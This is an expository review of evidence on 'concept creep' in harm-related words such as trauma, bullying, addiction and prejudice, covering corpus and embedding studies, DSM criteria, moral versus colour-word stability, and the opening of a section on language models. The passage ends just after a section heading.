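A corpus can also change because publishers, or the people who compile it, include different kinds of text. When Hamilton and colleagues searched the full Google Books collection for the words that had changed most, scientific terms dominated the list because the mix of books had changed. They switched to fiction, but "romance" then appeared among the ten most changed words, partly because some scanned covers carried advertisements. "Male" was also on the list because people had begun to use it in discussions of gender equality, though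 its meaning had not changed.

Vylomova and Haslam had a similar difficulty with general English. They combined a historical corpus with a contemporary one that begins in 1990 and includes television and other spoken language, so a jump around 1990 may come from switching corpora.

Shuffling doesn't solve this problem because it removes changes in topic and genre along with changes in meaning, so a difference between real and shuffled text could come from any of them. A better control is to use a corpus with a constant mix of genres, or the same journals or newspapers throughout, though even a single journal can take up new topics.

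Researchers can also measure control words, whose meanings they expect to be stable. Baes and colleagues chose "perception", a psychological term with no special connection to harm. Its scores also showed significant trends, which suggests that some of the movement in harm-related words may come from changes in psychology as a whole. A harm-related word should therefore change more than the control word, since a significant trend alone is not enough. "Perception" may have changed for reasons of its own, so a group of neutral words with similar frequencies would be a more convincing control. Baes and colleagues also suggested that later studies use shuffled text as a control, which would help account for noise but not for changes in topic.

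### From contexts to the boundary of a concept

Even a perfect corpus would record how people use a word, but not exactly which cases they think it covers. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026) gives "moon" as an example of widening, because the word once referred mainly to the Earth's satellite and now also covers those of other planets. Its contexts could have become just as varied if people had still written only about the Earth's moon, but in a wider range of texts, such as poems, tide tables and plans for space travel.

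Critics of wide concepts can make those concepts look wider. A columnist who writes that divorce is not a trauma puts "divorce" next to "trauma", just like a therapist who writes that it is. The same can happen when people label text by hand. In the study of "schizophrenia", Baes and Haslam counted sentences that rejected the split-personality idea as examples of that sense.

One solution is to sort uses by sense before comparing periods. *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change* (2024) describes the standard way to do this with human judges. The judges rate how close pairs of uses are in meaning, a program groups the uses rated as similar, and researchers compare the size of each group across periods. According to *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026), researchers now also use language models to make such judgments.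 This is cheaper, but a model trained mostly on recent text might assign a modern sense to an old use.

Sorting a word's uses by sense would separate a head injury from a psychological trauma, but most concept creep happens within a single sense. One dictionary definition of "bullying" may cover both a year-long campaign and a single humiliating post. Likewise, the stable proportions for "schizophrenia" can't show that the boundary of the illness stayed fixed, because a milder case would still count as psychiatric. The evidence for a fixed boundary comes mainly from the diagnostic criteria.

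To find a concept's boundary, researchers would have to record what happened in each case, how severe it was, and whether the writer accepted or rejected the label. They could then compare cases of similar severity across decades. This would be slow, and many texts don't give enough detail. Journal abstracts, which make up much of the evidence on harm-related concepts, seldom describe individual cases.

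## What decades of text show about harm concepts

Written definitions of bullying, trauma and other harms have widened, but most people never read them. Researchers have measured harm-related words in several large corpora to find out whether usage widened too. Some words broadened, others hardly changed or narrowed, and the same word sometimes broadened in one corpus and narrowed in another.

### Breadth of use

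Vylomova and colleagues ran the first such test in 2019, on 871,340 abstracts from 875 psychology journals. For each decade from the 1980s to the 2010s, they measured the semantic breadth of five words, meaning how varied their contexts were. "Addiction", "bullying" and "harassment" broadened since the 1990s, "trauma" stayed about as broad, and "prejudice" narrowed somewhat.

The result for "trauma" is surprising, because psychologists came to use the word far more often over the same period. But the word may already have been broad by 1980, when the measurements begin.

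In their 2021 chapter, Vylomova and Haslam measured the same words with a different kind of word embedding and added a corpus of general American English. The corpus contained 253,597 texts from 1970 to 2017, including fiction, newspapers, magazines and television, but no academic journals. They report in the abstract that most of the concepts "became broader and milder over the last few decades", but they also conclude that the trajectories were "neither consistent nor linear". In the psychology abstracts, "bullying" broadened from the 1990s to the 2000s and then narrowed, and "prejudice" also narrowed in the 2010s. In general English, "bullying" hardly changed.

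The evidence that these concepts have spread to milder cases is even weaker. Breadth mostly reflects horizontal creep, so Vylomova and Haslam inferred vertical creep from the words closest to each concept. In the psychology abstracts, for example, "microassault" and "microinsult" moved closer to "prejudice". "Trauma" moved closer to both "mild" and "severe", but one of its nearest neighbours in the 2010s was "mtbi", an abbreviation for mild traumatic brain injury, so some of the traumas described as mild were probably head injuries.

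The method may also understate change. "Microinsult" already appears among the neighbours of "prejudice" in the 1980s, long before research on microaggressions became common. Each decade's embeddings started from those of the whole corpus, so some later associations probably leaked into earlier decades.

Iacob and Uban (2026), in *A Computational Analysis of the Emergence of Therapy-speak in Social Media*, extended the psychology corpus to 2025 and compared it with Reddit comments, using text from 2010 onward in both. They measured 13 words, including the original five, with a language model that computes a separate embedding for each use. Nine of the 13 broadened in the psychology abstracts, but only three did in general Reddit discussions. These counts reflect only the direction of each trend, so a slight broadening counts as much as a large one.

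| Concept | Psychology abstracts, 1980s–2010s (Vylomova and colleagues) | Psychology abstracts, to 2017 (Vylomova and Haslam) | General American English, to 2017 (Vylomova and Haslam) | Psychology abstracts, from 2010 (Iacob and Uban) | General Reddit, from 2010 (Iacob and Uban) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Broader | Steadily broader | Slightly broader | Broader | Narrower |
| Bullying | Broader | Broader, then narrower | Little change | Broader | Narrower |
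| Harassment | Broader | Broader in the 1990s, then stable | Broader in the 2000s | Narrower | Narrower |
| Trauma | Little change | Slightly broader | Broader | Broader | Broader |
| Prejudice | Somewhat narrower | Narrower in the 2010s | Broader | Narrower | Narrower |

"Trauma" neither broadened nor narrowed in the original study, but it broadened in all the later comparisons in the table. However, Iacob and Uban also looked at Reddit forums about psychology, where it narrowed along with the other four words.

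A concept's measured breadth can fall without the concept shrinking. Around 2010, Reddit users wrote "toxic" near "chemical" and "health", but from 2015 they wrote it much more often near "masculinity" and "relationship". The word had come to cover harmful people and attitudes as well as harmful substances, which looks like horizontal creep. Yet its measured breadth in general discussions fell, presumably because the new use became so common that most of the contexts resembled one another.

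### Emotional severity

To measure vertical creep, researchers have mostly used a severity score. *The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology* (Baes, Vylomova and colleagues, 2023) calculated it by adding people's ratings of how unpleasant and how emotionally intense the words near "trauma" were. The score can range from 2 to 18, and vertical creep should lower it.

In the psychology abstracts, the score did fall between 1974 and 2017, but only slightly. The trend accounted for about 7% of the variation between years and only just reached statistical significance (p = .048). It was clearer for nouns alone (p = .013), which are more likely to name the traumatic events themselves. The results differed for the score's two components, unpleasantness and intensity. Only the neighbours' unpleasantness fell significantly across all words, while only their intensity did among nouns.

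Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023), in *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?*, applied the same score to texts from 1970 to 2018. They found that "anxiety" and "depression" had both become more severe, in psychology abstracts and in general American English, although they had expected both words to become milder. The trend was strongest for "anxiety" in the abstracts, where the year accounted for 73% of the variation in the score, compared with 13% to 34% in the other three cases.

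Much of the rise seems to come from a change in what people were writing about. In the 1970s, the most common neighbours of "anxiety" in psychology abstracts were "test", "state" and "measure". From the 1980s, the most common was "depression", with "disorder" and "symptom" later close behind. "Depression" has a severity score of 11.8, compared with 7.9 for the average neighbour. "Anxiety", which scores 11.4, became the most common neighbour of "depression", also in the 1980s. So whenever researchers studied the two conditions together, each word raised the other's score, even if the researchers didn't think either condition had become worse.

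Pisl, Bucur and Podina (2025), in *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression*, tried to separate a change of topic from a change of meaning, using the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles from 1970 to 2023. The severity of "anxiety" and "trauma" showed no significant trend. The severity of "depression" rose significantly, but only by about 0.2 points over the whole period. Replacing one average neighbouring word in twenty with "anxiety" would have nearly the same effect.

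Pisl and colleagues then rated each text by how close its vocabulary was to words such as "therapy" and "diagnosis". "Depression" had a higher severity in texts about mental health than in texts about the economy, and the newspaper increasingly used the word in texts about mental health. Once the researchers took this into account, the year of publication made no significant difference to the word's severity. The most likely explanation is that journalists wrote more about clinical depression and relatively less about economic slumps, not that clinical depression came to sound worse.

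Pisl and colleagues report that a 2023 study of general American English by Baes, Haslam and Vylomova found a fall in the severity of "grief", "stress", "worry" and "addiction", but not of "anger" or "distress". In the *New York Times*, however, "grief" showed no trend and "worry" became more severe.

| Word | Psychology abstracts | General American English | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma | Small fall | Not tested | No clear change |
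| Anxiety | Large rise | Small rise | No clear change |
| Depression | Small rise | Rise | Small rise, explained by context |
| Grief | Not tested | Fall | No clear change |
| Stress | Not tested | Fall | Not tested |
| Worry | Not tested | Fall | Small rise |
| Addiction | Not tested | Fall | Not tested |

Pisl and colleagues suspect that differences between corpora may be larger than the trends researchers are trying to detect. The choice of word also matters, since "worry" became more severe in the newspaper while "worried" did not. "Trauma" appeared only 1,559 times there, so its flat result may also come from having too little data.

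### What a rise in severity would mean

Taken at face value, the rise for anxiety and depression contradicts the claim of vertical creep. If people now use "anxiety" for milder states as well as severe ones, the words around it should be milder on average. A rise could even mean that the concept has narrowed and no longer covers ordinary nervousness.

But the score is based on the language around a word, not on the experience the word describes. Imagine a student who feels sick before an exam. In 1975 a magazine might have said that the student had some anxiety about the test, and in 2015 that the student had symptoms of an anxiety disorder. The feeling is the same, but the second description has a higher severity score. If clinical terms have spread to ordinary distress in this way, the concept of an anxiety disorder has widened to include milder cases while its severity score has risen.

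Xiao and colleagues suggest that this may be one way vertical creep happens, though they describe their result as pathologising, the opposite of what they had predicted. Their suggestion is plausible, but if a fall in severity counts as vertical creep, and a rise counts as vertical creep in clinical language, then no trend in the severity score could count against the theory.

One result from the newspaper study does fit the idea that clinical language has spread. Pisl and colleagues tracked eight everyday words for low or anxious feelings, including "sad", "fear" and "grief", and all eight increasingly appeared in texts about mental health. This is the most consistent trend in any of these studies. It could mean that people now interpret ordinary sadness as a psychiatric matter, or only that the newspaper publishes more articles about psychiatry, which often mention such feelings.

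### The same patients under successive manuals

Fabiano and Haslam's meta-analysis of successive DSM editions avoids these difficulties because it doesn't depend on word statistics. If 40 out of 100 patients meet the old criteria for a disorder and 50 of the same patients meet the new ones, the new criteria are looser. Criteria did not loosen in general between 1980 and 2013, though they did for some disorders, including attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

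The *New York Times* study has a similar result. The average severity of the names of specific disorders fell over time, but when Pisl and colleagues analysed 19 of the names separately, 18 showed no trend and one rose. The average can fall if newer names, such as ADHD and Asperger's syndrome, appear in milder contexts than older ones such as schizophrenia. That would be horizontal creep, with psychiatry covering more kinds of condition without lowering the threshold for the old ones. Pisl and colleagues also mention the possibility that newspapers now write more about the milder disorders because more readers can relate to them.

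The meta-analysis can't detect a change in how doctors apply the criteria, because the researchers in each study applied both editions at about the same time. Uta Frith, a psychologist who has studied autism since 1966, argues in *Autism spectrum disorder* (2026) that the core criteria for autism have persisted but widened somewhat, and that clinicians also interpret them more loosely. The earliest population survey found autism in 4 of every 10,000 children in the English county of Middlesex. A recent study of British schoolchildren found it in 1 of every 57, about 44 times the earlier rate. In Sweden, the share of autism cases that also involved intellectual disability fell from 55.8% in 2001 to 6.7% in 2020.

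Doctors may have become better at finding autistic people they used to miss. Frith doubts that this explains the whole increase, because the increase is concentrated among people diagnosed after childhood, especially women. Frith argues that if doctors were catching up on overlooked girls, they should also be diagnosing many more girls early, and they aren't. The argument is reasonable, but girls whose difficulties show only in adolescence would produce the same pattern. Prevalence figures alone can't show whether the threshold for diagnosis fell or detection improved.

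Baes and colleagues cite a comparable check for trauma, a 2001 study which found that replacing the DSM-III definition of a traumatic event with the DSM-IV one raised estimates of exposure by 22%. This is better evidence that the concept widened than any of the severity scores, because it compares two definitions directly. However, DSM-5 later removed some of the added events.

### Frequency and the direction of influence

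Words for harm have also become more common. Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019) studied digitised books from 1900 to 2007 and dated the rise to about 1980. According to the University of Melbourne's *What is trauma?*, books mention trauma six times as often as they did half a century ago, and psychology articles mention it 25 times as often.

People can talk about a thing more without changing their concept of it, as they did with viruses in 2020. But if successful concepts spread like successful species, as Haslam suggested, using a concept more often could help to widen it. Baes and colleagues report that a 2021 study by the same group found that the rising frequency of "trauma" helped to predict its breadth. In their own study, the word's severity tended to be lower following years in which psychologists used it more often, even allowing for the general trend.

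This is weak evidence of a cause. The analysis used up to 11 terms to explain 35 years of data, and a program had selected those terms from a very large number of combinations. A model this flexible can fit chance patterns in the data. Something else might also have affected both frequency and severity. Baes and colleagues mention the PTSD diagnosis, which has generated a large volume of research since 1980.

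Haslam also proposed that wider concepts spread from psychology to the public. The 2021 study found links over time between psychology and the wider culture. In the work on anxiety and depression, "depression" became the word most often found near "anxiety" in psychology abstracts in the 1980s, but in general American English only in the 2000s. "Disorder" also became common near "anxiety" about a decade earlier in the abstracts than in general English. This order fits the idea that the public learned the clinical vocabulary from psychologists, but something else could have influenced both groups and reached psychologists first.

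Some words spread from academic psychology into general use, but Iacob and Uban think the current uses of "toxic" and "gaslighting" probably didn't start there. In the abstracts, "toxic" still mostly describes harmful substances.

### Reasons to doubt a general trend

A sceptic could accept these findings and still deny that harm-related concepts in general have widened. In the tables above, no concept broadened in every corpus, and severity rose about as often as it fell. Haslam chose the original concepts because they seemed to have widened. A fairer test would include harm-related words not chosen for that reason, such as "cruelty" or "injury".

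Researchers have also done little to show that broadening is particular to harm concepts. Vylomova and Haslam acknowledge that they did not establish whether other kinds of concepts had broadened too, and later trends in the control word "perception" suggest that some may have.

Small choices in the analysis may also affect the results. Vylomova and Haslam tried counting 3, 7 and 9 words on either side of each concept and kept 9 because the results were smoother. That was sensible, but with only four or five decades to compare, a different number might have reversed a trend.

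Almost all of this evidence is in English, and Haslam's group at Melbourne produced most of it. The outside studies are only partly independent, since Iacob and Uban extended the group's corpus and Pisl and colleagues used the group's severity score. Later summaries are also firmer than the original results. In 2019, Vylomova and colleagues described the breadth of "trauma" as relatively static, but Baes and colleagues cite that study as showing that the word's contexts became more diverse. A little evidence comes from Czech, in which Pisl found that everyday adjectives have acquired clinical connotations.

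Haslam's defenders can reply that the written definitions changed even if the measured semantic breadth of the words stayed flat. For example, a single humiliating post can now count as bullying.

This reply is convincing about the particular definitions but less convincing about a general trend, because someone could also collect definitions that became narrower, as the definition of trauma did in 2013. The definitions also don't show that journalists, teachers or parents followed the experts. Creep seems to have happened, but patchily, as the sceptic says.

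### How strong the evidence is for each concept

The evidence for horizontal creep is strongest for addiction. In psychology abstracts, the nearest neighbours of "addiction" included "heroin", "narcotic" and "methadone" in the 1980s, and "internet", "gaming" and "cybersex" by the 2010s. This shift is consistent with DSM-5, which groups gambling disorder with substance use disorders. The public may not have broadened the concept as much. In general American English, "addiction" moved closer to "opiate" over the last two decades of the study, and its neighbours came to include "oxycontin" and "painkiller". The only sign of vertical creep in these texts is the fall in severity in one study of general English.

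The extension of the concept of bullying to adults and the internet is also well supported. "Workplace" and "cyber" both moved closer to "bullying" in the abstracts, as expected from the definitions. The case for vertical creep rests on the definitions alone, because none of these studies measured the severity of "bullying".

It is less certain that the concept of harassment has broadened. It seemed to broaden in the 1990s, but that may be partly an effect of the small samples from the 1980s, and it has narrowed since 2010. The two earlier studies used the same collection of abstracts, but Vylomova and colleagues found that "harassment" had moved closer to "workplace", while Vylomova and Haslam found that it had moved away. Both found that it had moved closer to "online" and "cyber".

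There is no reasonable doubt that the meaning of "trauma" has extended from body to mind. Even after 1980, the word became less associated with "physical" and more associated with "psychological" in the abstracts. Vertical creep has good support in the American diagnostic criteria up to 1994, but the only evidence for it in text is one small decline in psychology abstracts, which did not appear in the newspaper.

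The textual evidence for concept creep is weakest for prejudice. Its breadth fell in psychology abstracts in all three studies, although "antigay" moved closer to it, which fits the concept's extension from race to sexual orientation. The case that prejudice has broadened relies mainly on what psychologists have written about the concept, such as their work on implicit prejudice and microaggressions.

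The concept of mental disorder has clearly crept horizontally, but there is good evidence of looser criteria only for ADHD and some other diagnoses. Texts on anxiety and depression have come to use more clinical vocabulary, but this doesn't show whether people now apply the words "anxiety" and "depression" to milder states.

None of the studies in the tables measured "abuse", although it was one of Haslam's original six concepts. The claim that its meaning widened to include emotional harm and neglect therefore rests on the history of how abuse has been defined and studied.

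## Whether moral words change more than words for what is perceived

There is only weak evidence that moral words such as "cruel" and "abuse" drift more over time than perceptual words such as "blue" and "loud", and the history of colour words partly contradicts the idea. Many people would expect moral words to drift more because they carry a judgment of good or bad, and people's judgments have changed a great deal. Perceptual words apply to things because of how they look, sound or feel, and human eyes have not changed since 1800. If moral words do drift more, concept creep is one example of a general instability in moral vocabulary.

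### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of moral and perceptual words should use words that are similar in frequency and number of senses and are the same part of speech. Otherwise, the choice of words could produce the expected answer. "Blue" is a common word that children learn early, while "prejudice" is rarer and people learn it later, so if "prejudice" turned out to have changed more, its moral content might not be the reason. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that verbs change more than nouns, and nouns more than adjectives. Comparing the verb "abuse" with the adjective "blue" would therefore be biased towards finding more change in "abuse", even if moral content had no effect.

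A fair comparison needs to measure what each word covers, as well as which words appear near it. Since the 2000 presidential election, American journalists have called states that vote Democratic "blue states". This changed the contexts in which "blue" appears but not the range of shades it covers.

### Rates of change across the vocabulary

Hamilton and colleagues used their embeddings to propose two general laws. According to the law of conformity, frequent words change more slowly. According to the law of innovation, words with more senses change faster than equally frequent words with fewer. Together they give

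rate of change ∝ f^a × d^b

where f is a word's frequency and d stands for its number of senses. Across English, French, German and Chinese, the estimates of a ran from −1.24 to −0.30, and those of b from 0.08 to 0.53. If a were −0.5, a word used 100 times as often as another would change a tenth as fast.

The researchers calculated d from the words that appear near a word, not from its dictionary senses. A word has a high d if its neighbours seldom appear near one another. "Postage" has a low d because its neighbours "mail" and "letter" also appear near each other, while "yet" and "even" have a high d because they appear in all sorts of contexts.

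Both laws may be partly products of the method. Kutuzov and colleagues point out that the shuffled texts that cast doubt on the effect of frequency also reproduced the effect of number of senses. There is still reason to match the words, because comparing unmatched words is misleading even if frequency affects only the measurements and not the meanings.

*Diachronic semantic change in language is constrained by how people use and learn language* (Li and Siew, 2022) comes closest to a controlled comparison. Li and Siew measured how similar each word's contexts in 2000 were to its contexts about two centuries earlier, using Google Books and a smaller corpus with a balanced mix of genres. They then tested which properties of a word predicted its stability, holding the other properties constant. The table gives the range of standardised coefficients from three models for each corpus. A positive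 coefficient means words with more of the property were more stable.

| Property of the word | Google Books, 1800–2000 | Balanced corpus, 1820–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Emotionality (very pleasant or very unpleasant) | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Number of senses (variety of contexts) | −0.01 to 0.02 | −0.22 to −0.09 |
| Age at which people learn it | −0.24 to −0.14 | −0.32 to −0.16 |

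Concrete words were slightly more stable in five of the six models, but the age at which people learn a word mattered about twice as much. Emotional words were no less stable than neutral ones. This counts against the idea that words change because people have strong feelings about what they name, though the emotional words include non-moral ones like "birthday" and "vomit".

Concreteness is also a poor measure of whether a word names something perceived. "Car" is a very concrete word, but its similarity score between 1800 and 2000 was only 0.41, because it used to mean a horse-drawn vehicle. "Happy", which names a feeling, scored 0.73. *A Crosslingual Investigation of Conceptualization in 1335 Languages* (2023) reports that the concepts languages express most consistently are mostly concrete, but that many concrete concepts vary too, often because speakers have extended the words by metaphor.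 *Semantic Journeys* (2021) found that emoji whose meaning changed between 2012 and 2018 were more concrete than average.

### How fast languages replace their words

Linguists have also studied how often languages replace their word for a basic meaning. They take a list of about 200 meanings that nearly every language expresses and count how many unrelated words a language family has for each. Vejdemo and Hörberg (2016), in *Semantic Factors Predict the Rate of Lexical Replacement of Content Words*, note that the Indo-European languages in one large dataset have 46 unrelated groups of words for "dirty" but only 4 for "tongue".

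*Across the Curious Parallel of Language and Species Evolution* describes a study of 87 Indo-European languages in which word frequency explained half of the variation in how fast words are replaced. But that result depends heavily on the difference between grammatical words and other words. When Vejdemo and Hörberg looked only at nouns, verbs and adjectives in the same data, frequency and part of speech together explained about 15%. In their own model of such words, those with meanings that are easy to picture lasted longer, and this explained about 6% of the variation. How strongly a meaning arouses emotion made no significant difference.

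Meanings connected with harm are among both the most and the least stable on the list. According to *Some Structural Aspects of Language Are More Stable than Others*, the word for "to die" is replaced at most once in 10,000 years, while the word for "to stab" is replaced up to nine times. The list contains almost no moral vocabulary apart from "good" and "bad", so it can't show how stable moral words are in general.

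Replacing a word is also different from moving the boundary of a concept. English speakers once called all dogs "hund", but "dog" has since taken over that meaning, and *Linguistic evidence supports date for Homeric epics* notes that "hound" now refers mainly to hunting dogs and a few breeds. "Dog" and "hound" are everyday words for something anyone can see, and both changed meaning while speakers presumably went on recognising the same animals as dogs.

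### Moral words as a class

*Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2024) traces the history of moral words from two large lists, one compiled by psychologists and one taken from a historical thesaurus. For each decade from the 1800s to the 1990s, the researchers calculated how close a word's embedding was to the average embedding of modern moral words, relative to the average embedding of 1,200 neutral words. "Discrimination", for example, once mostly meant noticing differences between things, such as kinds of fruit, and later came to mean treating people unjustly.

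The first list had 396 words that had gained moral meaning, and the second had 442. These words had tended to shift from appearing alongside concrete words to appearing alongside abstract ones, against the general trend in English. A dictionary of metaphors showed a similar pattern over a longer period. Of its 273 recorded metaphors involving morality, 242 carried words into the moral domain and 31 carried them out of it.

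These counts are not evidence that moral words are unusually unstable. The researchers classed a word as changing if it had gained clearly more moral meaning than the average word on its list, so some words were likely to qualify even if the whole list had changed slowly. They also started from words that are moral today, so their list includes words that became moral but leaves out those that stopped being moral, which the researchers acknowledge they did not study. They used the neutral words to locate moral meaning rather than to compare rates of change.

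In an earlier version of this work, *Evolution of moral semantics through metaphorization*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2022) found that when words for vices gained moral meaning, the words around them became more unpleasant, while those around words for virtues did not. Before the 1860s, the words around "molestation" included "annoy" and "detain", and by the 1890s they included "intimidation". The word has since become much graver, and now suggests a serious crime where it once covered being pestered. This is roughly the reverse of vertical creep, so harm words can evidently narrow to worse cases as well as widen to milder ones.

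People can also change their moral attitude to something without changing their idea of what it is. Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026), in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, traced how strongly Americans associated more than 20,000 concepts with morality between the 1850s and the 2000s. Diseases became more closely associated with morality, supernatural beings became less so, and many concepts stayed morally neutral throughout. Smoking is a main example of a practice that people have come to judge morally, but someone who lit a cigarette in 1920 was smoking by today's standards too. A study of this kind shows how moral feeling has shifted, but that shift could be very large even if what the concept covers stayed the same.

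### Colour words

Even colour words, which should be the best example of stable perceptual words, have changed their boundaries many times. English had no separate word for orange until the sixteenth century, when speakers began to use the name of the fruit. They had already named the robin "redbreast", although most people would now call its breast orange. In Japanese, *ao* used to cover both green and blue. Most greens are now *midori*, but Japanese speakers still call a green traffic light *ao*.

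In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued that languages add basic colour terms in a fairly regular order. A language with only two such terms divides dark colours from light ones. The next term is for red, then yellow and green in either order, then blue, then brown, and later purple, pink, orange and grey. Each new term usually takes over part of an older term's range, so the meaning of a language's word for green may narrow when the language gains a word for blue. Berlin and Kay worked mostly from languages spoken in their own day, so they largely inferred the historical order.

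They also asked speakers of 20 languages to mark the range of each basic term on a chart of 329 colours and to point out its best example. People largely agreed on the best examples, even across languages, but were inconsistent about the boundaries, and the same person might draw them differently when repeating the task. In 2005 Terry Regier, Kay and Richard Cook examined data from 110 unwritten languages and found that the best examples clustered around the same few colours, including those English speakers consider the best red and the best yellow.

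Not everyone accepts that the centres are universal. Debi Roberson and colleagues studied the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea, whose language has five basic colour terms, with one boundary between terms running through the middle of what English speakers call green. Berinmo speakers found it easier to remember which of two colours they had seen when the two fell on opposite sides of that boundary, but not when they fell on opposite sides of the English boundary between green and blue. Words may therefore influence how people remember colours as well as how they describe them.

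Even so, people can tell two shades apart and still call them by the same word. An English speaker in 1400 could surely see that a robin's breast was not the colour of a cherry, but called both red. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue. In a 2007 experiment by Jonathan Winawer and colleagues, Russian speakers distinguished two blues faster when Russian had different names for them, and English speakers did not. Both groups could do the task, so the extra word affected speed more than ability.

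What people can see is therefore stable and, less certainly, so are the shades they find most typical. The boundaries between colours have moved considerably. The blue-dot experiment moved one boundary in less than an hour, but the historical changes are better evidence because they lasted for centuries and affected whole communities.

### Whether harm has a stable core

People who think the meaning of "harm" is less stable can reply that colour words at least have a physical basis. Most people have the same three types of colour receptor in their eyes, and instruments can measure the wavelength of light. A manufacturer can keep a painted chip in a dark drawer and use it fifty years later to check whether the factory's blue has changed. There is no comparable sample of cruelty, because even if a written description of a caning survived, readers in different periods would still have to judge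 whether it was cruel.

The best answer is that injury and suffering limit how far the meaning of "harm" can shift, much as light does for colour words. Burns and broken bones hurt people in every period, and onlookers can usually tell. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, observe that infants who hit and bite typically grow into children who condemn most forms of violence, although moral views also change over history. The laws of Hammurabi, written in Babylon nearly 4,000 years ago, set penalties for blinding someone's eye or breaking a bone, and modern readers need no explanation of why those count as harms.

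The same laws show how much can change around this core. A man who destroyed the eye of another man of his own rank was to lose an eye, but one who destroyed a slave's eye owed half the slave's price. The Babylonians could see that the slave had lost an eye, but they disagreed with us about how much that mattered and who had been wronged. More recently, *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (Leach, Kitchin and Sutton, 2023) found that the language of moral concern had come to extend further. An act may therefore start to count as cruel because people have begun to care about its victim, even if they always knew that the victim suffered.

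People also disagree about what excuses harm. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade "cruel and unusual punishments", yet drawing and quartering remained a legal punishment for treason until 1870. It clearly caused extreme suffering, so those who defended it presumably thought that treason deserved it. Intentions matter too, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* notes that the weight people give to intentions and outcomes seems to vary between people and contexts. Some scholars regard this variation as a major difference between cultures.

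People in different periods agree most clearly on what counts as "injury" and "suffering". They agree less on "cruel" and "abuse", which also depend on whose suffering counts and what can justify it. Nearly everyone has probably recognised some clear cases of cruelty, such as torturing a neighbour's child for fun. But this shared core is smaller than it first appears, because it includes only victims whom people already cared about and harms that nobody thought justified. Colour words don't depend on judgments about who matters or what is justified.

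Most concept creep has happened in less central cases, such as single incidents of bullying. In these cases, "bullying" resembles "red" before English had the word "orange", because people can see a difference that they don't yet have separate words for. The resemblance is weaker for psychological harm. Anyone with normal sight can check the colour of a robin's breast, but humiliation or neglect may leave no visible sign, so people in the past may have failed to notice some of the harm as well as to name it.

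*Evolution of emotion semantics* (Xu, Stellar and Xu, 2021) offers indirect support for the idea that the centre of a category is more stable than its edges. It found that over the past century, words for the most typical emotions changed meaning more slowly than words for less typical ones, even after allowing for word frequency. The pattern did not hold consistently for names of birds. The study also compared different words within a category, so it doesn't show that the typical cases of a single concept, such as cruelty, stay fixed.

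### A technical concept revised on purpose

A concept can be unstable even if it doesn't involve values. The ancient Greeks called the Sun, the Moon and five bright points of light planets, or "wanderers", because they moved against the fixed stars. After Copernicus, astronomers came to think of planets as bodies that orbit the Sun, so they added the Earth to the list and removed the Sun and Moon. They counted Ceres as a planet after its discovery in 1801, then reclassified it as an asteroid when they found many similar bodies nearby.

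In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet in the solar system must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. Astronomers had found other bodies of similar size to Pluto beyond Neptune, and had to either admit more planets or exclude Pluto. Nothing about Pluto itself had changed, and few people thought the vote was a moral matter.

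Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn have counted as planets through every change in the word's definition. "Planet" thus has a stable core and a moving boundary, much as colour words do, although experts moved the boundary of "planet" deliberately. The DSM's revisions of trauma were also deliberate. Harm concepts may appear unstable partly because they are used in professions that revise their definitions every few years, whereas no committee revises the definition of "cruel".

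Words can also change meaning a lot without the influence of values or committees. In *Dynamic Bernoulli Embeddings for Language Evolution*, Rudolph and Blei (2017) found that US senators' use of "computer" changed dramatically between 1858 and 1986, and that "intelligence" moved from its psychological sense towards the sense of information that governments gather.

### The comparison that is missing

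No study seems to have compared moral and perceptual words while matching them on the properties that affect how fast words change meaning. A good one might compare 50 moral adjectives such as "cruel" and "unfair", 50 perceptual ones such as "blue" and "bitter", and 50 that are neither, such as "annual", all matched for frequency, number of senses and the age at which people learn them. It would draw the words from a dictionary published at the start of the period studied, so that words that later lost their moral meaning have the same chance of inclusion as those that kept it.

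Word embeddings, with shuffled text as a control, could show whether the contexts of moral words have changed more than those of words for what is perceived. Paint catalogues and dyers' sample books might supply dated examples of what each colour word covered, if the samples have not faded. Court reports could supply examples for "cruel", since they describe what someone did as well as what the judge called it. Raters could then score the severity of each act without seeing the judge's label.

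The remaining difficulty is that shades and severity have no common unit. One solution is to divide each boundary's movement by how much speakers disagreed about it in the first place:

relative shift = (later boundary − earlier boundary) / spread of boundaries among speakers in the earlier period

Suppose speakers in 1950 put the edge of "blue" at 40 on a hundred-point scale of hue, with a standard deviation of 4, and speakers in 2020 put it at 38. The relative shift, which is the change divided by the earlier standard deviation, is −0.5. If the severity needed for "cruel" fell from 60 to 45 on another scale, and the earlier standard deviation was 10, the relative shift is −1.5, three times as large. This measure would make a concept look stable if people had always disagreed widely about it, which may be truer of cruelty than of blue, so researchers should also report how much people disagreed.

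The third group, the neutral words, would help explain the result. If moral words changed more than both other groups, that would be good evidence that values make concepts less stable. But if moral and neutral words changed equally and only the perceptual words did not change, it would be more accurate to say that perception makes concepts unusually stable.

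## Which period's concept of harm a language model learns

A language model learns to predict the next word in text from many periods, usually without any indication of which period's usage of a word such as "bullying" to follow. Its answers therefore depend on the mix of dates in the text, any hints about date in the question, and the question's wording. They also depend on post-training, which shapes them with examples, ratings or written rules.

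### How a period gets into the answers

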